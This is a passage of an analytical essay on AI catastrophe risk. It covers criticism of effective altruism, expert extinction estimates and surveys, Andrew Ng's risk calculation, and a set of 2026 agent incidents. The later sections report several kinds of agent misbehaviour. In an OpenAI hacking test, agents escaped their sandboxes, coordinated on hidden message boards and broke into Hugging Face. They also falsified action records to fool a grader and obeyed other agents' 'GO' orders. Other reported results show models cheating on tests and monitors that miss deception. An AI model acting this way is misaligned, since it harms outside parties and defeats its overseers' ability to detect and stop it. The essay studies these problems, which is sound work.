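| In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two of the movement's funds | Coxon belonged to the movement before he worked on AI |
| In 2022 Coxon reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation | The movement's main donors supported him as one of their own |
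| 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, has advised people to take jobs at frontier labs and change them from within | Coxon joined OpenAI and Anthropic in order to do this |
| Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which informs the public about what AI may do | He timed his resignation for effect, as part of an orchestrated media strategy |

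The evidence varies in quality. The scholarship programme existed, but Goertzel takes the sum from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits, and calls the exact figure "online gossip" because individual records no longer appear to be public. The scholarship, if Coxon received it, is better evidence of belief than a fellowship at a college that has taken a grant, which shows very little about a fellow's views.

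These facts are much weaker evidence of a coordinated plan. Encouraging people to work at a lab is different from encouraging them to resign from one in front of 100 million people. Coxon may well have timed his resignation, as most people who resign in protest do, but he would not have needed a network to do that. Constantin found no sign of coordination in the posts that followed. Obsolete offers a simpler explanation for the size of the audience, that weeks of news about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face had already prepared people to listen.

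Goertzel makes a fairer complaint about disclosure. He thinks it "fine" that Coxon viewed the labs as an effective altruist, but objects that Coxon did not present himself as one. Readers do learn more from an engineer who became frightened through the work than from one who already was when he joined. But Coxon's best-known claim was that people at the labs believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, confirmed much of it.

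Other writers worry about the movement's money. Pirate Wires predicts that newly rich AI employees will give through a small group of funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which will make those funders "very powerful, very quickly". Jacobin complains that the movement's circle of concern increasingly "ends at other effective altruists". Robinson answers that global health and development has received "much more money than AI" for many years, although AI safety now gets the most emphasis. That is a good reply to people who think the movement cares only about AI, but a weak one to concerns about influence, because a policy adviser's salary costs far less than a national supply of malaria nets and may do more to shape a law.

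Some critics think this influence benefits the labs. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry to restrain it, and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" whose sale of shares would bring the movement billions of dollars. Khosla, by contrast, thinks effective altruists hold AI back. Khosla and Williams can both be right about different people, since the movement includes both lab employees with shares and campaigners who want the labs closed, though this makes it harder to fit them all into one coordinated plan.

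### What the movement's faults can show about AI

A donor's fraud does not affect how safe or dangerous an AI system is. Anyone can check the records to see whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, without trusting an effective altruist. Singer counts such incidents in the movement's favour because its members warned a decade ago that AI might not follow people's wishes. They deserve credit for that warning, but he defines a "misaligned" system as one with a propensity to want to destroy humanity, and an agent that breaks into a computer to finish its task has not shown that propensity.

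The movement's faults matter more where its claims depend on judgement, as an estimate of the chance of extinction does. Semafor described the movement's AI safety groups as "incredibly isolated" and said they rarely drew on existing expertise even about bioterrorism, one of their main concerns. People who read the same essays and attend the same conferences are likely to make the same mistakes. If n people give estimates with equally large errors, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

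n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the opinions of 1,000 people have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two independent opinions. The correlation is only an illustration, but it shows why a thousand worried effective altruists add little to the first few, and why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who came to the subject by another route, add more. The same arithmetic applies to investors who have the same holdings and talk to one another.

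Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has put millions into effective altruism's non-profits and into AI start-ups. While Altman's future at OpenAI was still undecided, Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to overrule its investors for humanity's benefit, but they lost to those investors and the staff in five days. Tallinn's conclusion is a reason not to trust a lab merely because well-meaning people sit on its board, whether or not those people are right about the danger of AI.

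## How likely AI experts think a catastrophe is

Well-known people in AI have put the chance that it causes a catastrophe anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%. Jensen Huang puts it at about zero, and Evan Hubinger at about one in ten. Two people that far apart are much less likely to want the same policy than two who disagree only about effective altruism or the motives of AI companies.

### The estimates side by side

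The estimates date from different years and cover different outcomes and time spans:

| Who | When | Estimate | Of what | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | 0% | The end of the world | By 2030 |
| Andrew Ng | December 2023 | 1 in 10 million | Extinction after an AI takeover | 100 years |
| Yann LeCun | 2023 | Under 1% | Existential catastrophe | Not stated |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated |
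| Dario Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 2024 | 99% | Existential catastrophe | Not stated |

Bengio's and Amodei's figures appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's appear in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). "P(doom)" is a half-joking term in AI for the probability of catastrophe.

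The time spans explain little of the gap. If the danger is the same every year, a probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly risk of:

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

That gives about 1% a year for Hubinger, 0.4% to 0.7% for Hinton and one in a billion for Ng. On the same assumption, Hubinger's figure implies a chance of more than 3% by the start of 2030.

Estimates of the risk depend on how catastrophe is defined. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, published several estimates in 2023, which are shown in a diagram in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and of a takeover that killed most people within those ten years at 11%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate only as "about 50%", which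 a reader could take as the chance that everyone dies. In September 2026 he gave no number, but saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

The word "catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody changed course. The paper counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina passed in 2005.

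Hinton's estimate varies by source. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10% to 20%, Alexander quotes him as saying "between 10% and 50%", and *The Economics of p(doom)* gives about 50%. Hinton has said that his own estimate is above 50%, but that he quotes the lower range to account for colleagues who think the danger is smaller.

### Andrew Ng's calculation

Ng is unusual among the critics in showing how he reached his number. In his Senate statement, Ng listed three things that would all have to happen and estimated each:

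1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He imagines a system that someone asks to reduce carbon emissions and that decides to remove the people. He put this below 0.1%, because he thought current systems already knew that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to identify the rogue one and stop it. He put this below 1%, because companies and universities are getting better at spotting such risks.
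3. The rogue system gains the means to kill every last person, for example by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons. He put this below 1%, because killing everyone would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable.

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

At that rate, Ng wrote, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and said it included "debatable assumptions", but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

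Unlike most estimates, Ng's lets critics point to the step they reject. But multiplying the three numbers is correct only if the second and third are the probabilities of those steps given that the earlier ones have happened. A system capable enough to go rogue without its makers noticing would probably also be good at hiding from other systems. And if companies train their systems in similar ways, a fault in one may also exist in the others meant to catch it. With 10% for the first step and 30% for each of the others, the result is 0.9%, or 90,000 times Ng's figure. The billion-year figure is also right only if the risk stays the same from one century to the next, although AI changes a great deal in a single year.

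The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He multiplied six probabilities, twice as many as Ng, and estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. So the method does not favour either side. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four probabilities and shows that changing their values can produce anything from LeCun's view to Yampolskiy's. It calls the experts' figures "guesstimates".

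### The surveys of AI researchers

A few famous people may not represent the views of the whole field, so AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed experts across it. The project asked almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the method of the 2023 survey. The project looked for contact details for everyone who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and wrote to the roughly 20,000 people whose details it found. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received about $50 each, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%.

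Each respondent got one of three randomly chosen versions of the main question. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. The third repeated the first but limited it to the next 100 years. A separate question asked everyone how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could outperform people at every task, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of the options.

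| Year | Respondents | Median risk | Share giving 10% or more | Want safety research to have higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 38% to 51% | |
| 2024 | 1,580 | | Over half | 72% |

The 2016 figures come from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and the 2023 range comes from Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey, which also covered people who had published at top AI venues. Alexander, who reports the shares in the table's last row, says most of these people were academics with no company affiliation.

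The 2024 result does not necessarily mean researchers had become more worried about extinction, since 51% had already given a probability of 10% or more under one of the 2023 wordings. It is clearer that support for safety research has grown since 2016.

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

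### How far to trust the answers

The wording of a question can lead to inconsistent estimates. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% for the same outcome caused by people failing to control AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause apparently made the danger easier to imagine.

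Ng had predicted an error of this kind. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's example of a tsunami hitting California, where vivid images lead people to overestimate the probability. An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) strongly supports him. They told people about some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people gave ordinary percentages. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into roughly one in 20 million, close to Ng's figure.

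The experiment does not show which answer is better, because a comparison with a lightning strike can lower a guess and a blank percentage box can raise it. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that the researchers who had thought most about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the others.

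Some critics object to asking for a probability of extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an AI Impacts survey because of its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When another survey asked researchers an open question about what worried them most, only 3% named an existential threat from out-of-control AI, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a person can put extinction at 5% and worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But the AI Impacts surveys don't prove that researchers are very worried about extinction.

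The people who answered may also differ from those who did not, and the effect of such differences can be large. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of about 50% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in that survey.

AI Impacts has good evidence that its median of 5% was not due to enthusiasts. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median among those who had hardly thought about them was also 5%. About 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. However, the response rate for 2024 was probably lower than 15%. AI Impacts mentions tens of thousands of people who did not respond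 that year, and if that means at least 20,000, no more than about 7% took part.

Even if all of the roughly 17,000 people who did not answer the 2023 survey thought the risk was zero, about a thousand published researchers would still have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. They would be a small minority of the field, but far more people than the leaders and safety teams of a few companies. The typical respondent in both industry and academia put the chance at at least 5%.

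The surveys therefore show that concern about extinction is neither a fringe view nor one held only by AI companies. Surveys about policy also found widespread concern. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported that a majority of national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported that survey.

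None of this shows the worried researchers are right. Émile Torres, a critic of the AI companies, said that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", according to Breezy Scroll. Grace and her co-authors themselves wrote that such predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

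Researchers' forecasts of AI progress justify the caution. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. By 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, their date for an even chance of human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the equivalent date moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the usual median for extinction was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If respondents had been calculating the risk, such large changes in timing ought to have affected their answers, so the 5% looks more like a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but worth taking seriously".

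Skilled forecasters give lower estimates than AI experts, but theirs are not obviously more accurate. Karger and colleagues also ran a tournament in 2022 in which "superforecasters", people with proven records on short-term questions, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. AI experts put it at 3%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025.

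### Why the experts disagree

Severin Field tried to find out what explains experts' estimates. He emailed 1,090 people a survey asking how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics.

The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would lack goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Other respondents saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. LeCun's and Marc Andreessen's arguments belong to the first cluster, and Stuart Russell's coffee robot argument belongs to the second.

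The clusters still overlapped. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these shares add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible and close to the position of Huang, who calls safety concerns legitimate but objects to the predictions of doom.

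Field's most quoted result concerns how well respondents knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The idea is central to the argument for extinction risk, but 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

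Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but his data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study, and even a few very worried and very well-read respondents can strengthen such a correlation.

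Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology, including one by Russell, or a news article that did not mention extinction. If ignorance were the main reason for doubt, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A five-minute reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far. Still, it would be rash to assume that LeCun or Ng would change his mind after reading more of the safety literature, since both have debated its best-known writers for years.

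Experts on both sides can be accused of ignorance. Field found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others.

### What the numbers imply

If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, Hubinger's 10% estimate implies 800 million deaths on average. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million implies 800, about as many as a few plane crashes might cause. Governments should spend very little on the danger if Ng is right, but it is one of the world's most important problems if Hubinger is right.

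Most people cannot be sure which of them is right. Suppose someone thinks Ng is probably correct but gives a probability d to Hubinger's figure being the better one. That person's own estimate of the risk should be:

(1 − d) × 1/10,000,000 + d × 1/10

| Chance that Hubinger's figure is the better one | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| 1 in a million | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 800,000 |
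| 1 in 100 | About 8 million |
| 1 in 10 | About 80 million |

A one-in-a-million doubt about Ng's estimate is enough to double the expected deaths. If the doubt is 1%, his estimate accounts for only 792 of the 8 million expected deaths. A 1% doubt about Hubinger's figure has almost no effect, because someone who is 99% sure that Hubinger is right still expects 792 million deaths. Relying on a number as small as Ng's requires more certainty than almost anyone can have about a technology this new.

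### The objection that the numbers are invented

One objection is that this arithmetic can make anything frightening. Ng wrote that he could no more prove AI harmless than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us. If someone put the chance of that at 10%, and we thought there was a 1% chance they were right, the expected deaths would also come to 8 million. Ng also objected to judging the risk by "taking the average of people's opinions", and Huang similarly complained that such figures are made up.

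In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no reliable way to estimate existential risk from AI. Forecasters can estimate some probabilities from past cases, as astronomers do when they count craters to estimate the danger from asteroids, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours. They can also work from a well-tested theory, but nobody has one for this. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check how well a person judges events that have never happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which takes the danger seriously, also says there is no standard method for calculating these probabilities.

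This is a strong reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, or to put it into a calculation and trust the answer to two digits. But it applies equally to estimates of one in 10 million, zero or "negligible". AI Impacts adds that governments cannot avoid guessing. A decision to speed up AI depends on a guess about the danger, even if nobody writes the guess down.

The comparison with aliens fails for a different reason. The 1% doubt needs a basis, and for AI that basis can be the views of Hinton, Bengio and about a thousand published researchers, as well as an argument whose steps people can examine. Astronomers have no comparable body of opinion about an alien attack. The expert opinion and the argument justify giving the higher estimates some weight, but they don't determine how much.

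Many decisions need only a rough estimate of the risk. If advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. No delay could do that on Ng's figure of one in 10 million. At the researchers' median of 5%, and if all of that were extinction, the delay would have to remove about a twelfth of the risk. So it would matter little whether the true figure was 5% or 10%, but a great deal whether it was closer to 5% or to one in 10 million. More surveys of the same researchers are unlikely to settle that, but the behaviour of real AI systems can at least test Ng's first two steps.

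## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show

Andrew Ng's estimate of one in 10 million assumes that leading AI systems rarely go rogue and that other systems catch the ones that do. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, although no person had told them to. Yann LeCun blames the break-in on bad security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" and says that today's models make a loss of control possible.

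### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent has to exploit a particular security flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, in sandboxes without internet access. The test's designers estimate that they accidentally made 30% to 40% of the targets impossible to beat in the intended way.

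The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered a place to leave messages for other agents, and asked for help. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. The agents divided up the work, and some gave orders to others. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, they began signing important messages cryptographically.

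The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then gained full control of a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and began stopping the tests.

The investigators could look for a motive because these models write out their reasoning as they work. Most of the agents already had the correct flag but had found it by a forbidden route. They expected an automated grader to read the record of their actions and fail them for it, so they looked for ways to fool the grader. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its flag, so those that already had the flag could have received full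 marks without the attack.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, which left out the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also does not know why many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, so it is hard to say how far they would have gone.

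The records were also too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. If reviewing models tend to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they check, Ng's confidence that other AI systems would catch a rogue one looks optimistic.

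### The case for careless engineering

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the people who built the sandboxes.

Much of OpenAI's account supports him. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related system failure in early July did not know how much this mattered. They fixed one flaw, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume, and within about a day the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

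OpenAI had also left existing protections out of these tests. Its software for monitoring models' reasoning and raising alarms was not running. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In later experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT users.

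OpenAI had at least tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. LeCun could fairly reply that a good design accounts for unknown flaws, especially when it has to contain agents that are expert at finding them.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed people, telling CNBC on 21 September that OpenAI's managers were responsible for the incident, "not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). He is right that the company should answer for the damage, but this does not explain why the agents behaved as they did, and what they did is still evidence about them.

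On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The company could obey such an order only if it could control its agents.

### Nvidia's answer

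Nvidia treats escaping agents as a problem that better products can solve, in keeping with Jensen Huang's view that safety is a matter of engineering. It says that Sentry, the monitoring half of the Open Agent Safety Platform it released in September, can isolate and stop an escaping agent within milliseconds. It also says the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach if labs had been using it "for model evaluation early on". Hong points out that a rush to guard against rogue agents would increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

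How much a second layer helps depends on whether the agents can talk to each other. Suppose that each of N agents has a small chance q of finding a way through a barrier. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. If 50,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of getting through a barrier, the chance that at least one gets through is about 99%. Adding a second barrier that is just as good but has different flaws cuts the chance of an escape to about 0.05%, if every agent has to beat both alone. But if the first agent through the first barrier tells the others how it did it, all 50,000 can start on the second, and the chance of an escape goes back up to about 99%.

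An alarm is therefore more useful than another barrier. If staff halt the whole test after one failed attempt, the agents get a few tries instead of 50,000. Sentry could provide such an alarm, and OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

### The case for a control problem

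LeCun's statement that the agents did what they were asked to do is wrong if he means their instructions. ExploitGym's instructions limited them to the specified flaw and included a warning that any other method would fail. Nobody asked them to contact each other, attack another company or falsify records. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and, a few words later, "Yet goal solution."

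He has a better case if he means the agents did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. It also thinks the unauthorised message boards grew out of exercises that taught agents to work together. These are ordinary causes that engineers can study. But the second step of the extinction argument describes exactly this kind of system, which learns to do what earned rewards and not what its makers wanted.

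Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in September. He said of today's systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He fears that an AI may derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people. The July agents formed a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless aim when they treated breaking into a company as a step towards a better test score.

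Some agents went further than Hinton's description in one respect, in that they stopped pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them and worked for what they called the "collective". Agents close to the end of their computing budget volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, so that others would learn how the grader worked. Others took orders from strangers. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", paused, and went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the main attack, more than 90% soon joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, so the behaviour was not inevitable.

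Similar behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found signs of similar agents at work since at least 6 March, including three attempts to hack public data providers, one of them an Australian government website. They link at least some of this activity to OpenAI. The security company Asymmetric Security examined the same activity using public records and concluded that the agents' original task was probably to look up health statistics and other data (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). When the agents had trouble finding the figures, they got round the limits of their sandbox. This makes it harder to explain the July incident by saying that OpenAI had told its agents to hack.

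Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped from sandboxes to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One careless team cannot account for all of these incidents, but LeCun, who has a low opinion of many labs' security, might argue that most teams are careless.

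### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict fewer incidents once labs repair their sandboxes and turn on their alarms, so a year with few incidents would not help much in deciding between them. They differ on what happens when a more capable model is placed in containment that held the previous one. If carelessness was the cause, incidents should stay rare as long as security staff do their jobs. If the agents are hard to control, they should keep finding gaps that nobody had considered, and the incidents that still happen should become more damaging and harder to detect.

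OpenAI's first repair failed almost at once, which fits the second explanation, but the people making it did not yet understand the problem. A case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), fits the first explanation. Staff accidentally set up a hacking test that no model could pass. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt triggered an alarm and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

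All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI tested tried to cheat in at least some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. This is encouraging for people who think the problem can be fixed.

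AISI warns that cheating could do more harm even if it doesn't become more frequent, because a model that is better at hacking can do more damage with each attempt and hide it more effectively. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, which OpenAI's alarms monitor.

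### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan, the testing company that Dan Hendrycks co-founded, published the widest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks and lists the results under loss of control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

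| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. The strongest models are at the top of this table, but they would be near the bottom if cheating were an unavoidable result of making AI more capable. Google's two models are also far apart. The company with the best result had trained its models to stop and say so when a task is impossible, after its agents attacked Hugging Face five months earlier. This is good evidence for LeCun's and Huang's view that developers can reduce this kind of misbehaviour by working on it.

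The 0.8% average is weaker evidence that cheating can be eliminated. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would have the same average, so a low score can hide a serious weakness. At that rate, a group of 1,200 agents would still include about 10 that cheated, and in July the message board started with a single agent asking for help. The July agents thought hard about how a grader would judge them. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently at work.

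Developers also need to know whether they have fixed the cause of cheating. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If cheating leads to more serious misbehaviour, reducing it might prevent that too. But training a model to avoid only the kinds of cheating its developers can recognise would improve its score without removing the cause.

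A fix also protects the public only from the companies that use it. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating, although Nvidia sells a product for containing other companies' agents. Anyone can download such models and run them in any sandbox, or without one.

### From a break-in to extinction

Software was escaping its makers' control decades before today's AI agents existed. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to spread quietly across the early internet. A design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled thousands of computers. The Morris worm was an ordinary security failure, and it could only repeat the methods Morris had written into it. The July incident was also a security failure, but the intruders were OpenAI's agents, which invented new methods, shared them and changed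 their plans when something failed.

The incident was still far from a threat to humanity. According to METR and OpenAI, the agents were trying to get a better test score, not to harm people. They depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them, and Hugging Face could lock them out by cancelling their credentials. They also showed little sign of a survival instinct. One agent that had plenty of its budget left, but believed it had already spoiled its score, agreed to end its run for the others' benefit and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." This is some evidence for LeCun's argument that machines do not value survival for its own sake. It also fits Stuart Russell's view that a machine protects itself when that serves its goal, since this agent thought it had little to gain by continuing.

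The most worrying detail is the tampering with records. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained falsified actions, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents falsified them to deceive an automated grader, and METR saw no case in which their reasoning about the deception was aimed at people. But people use the same records to supervise agents, so a technique that worked on the grader could also hide a dangerous action from the staff who are supposed to stop it.

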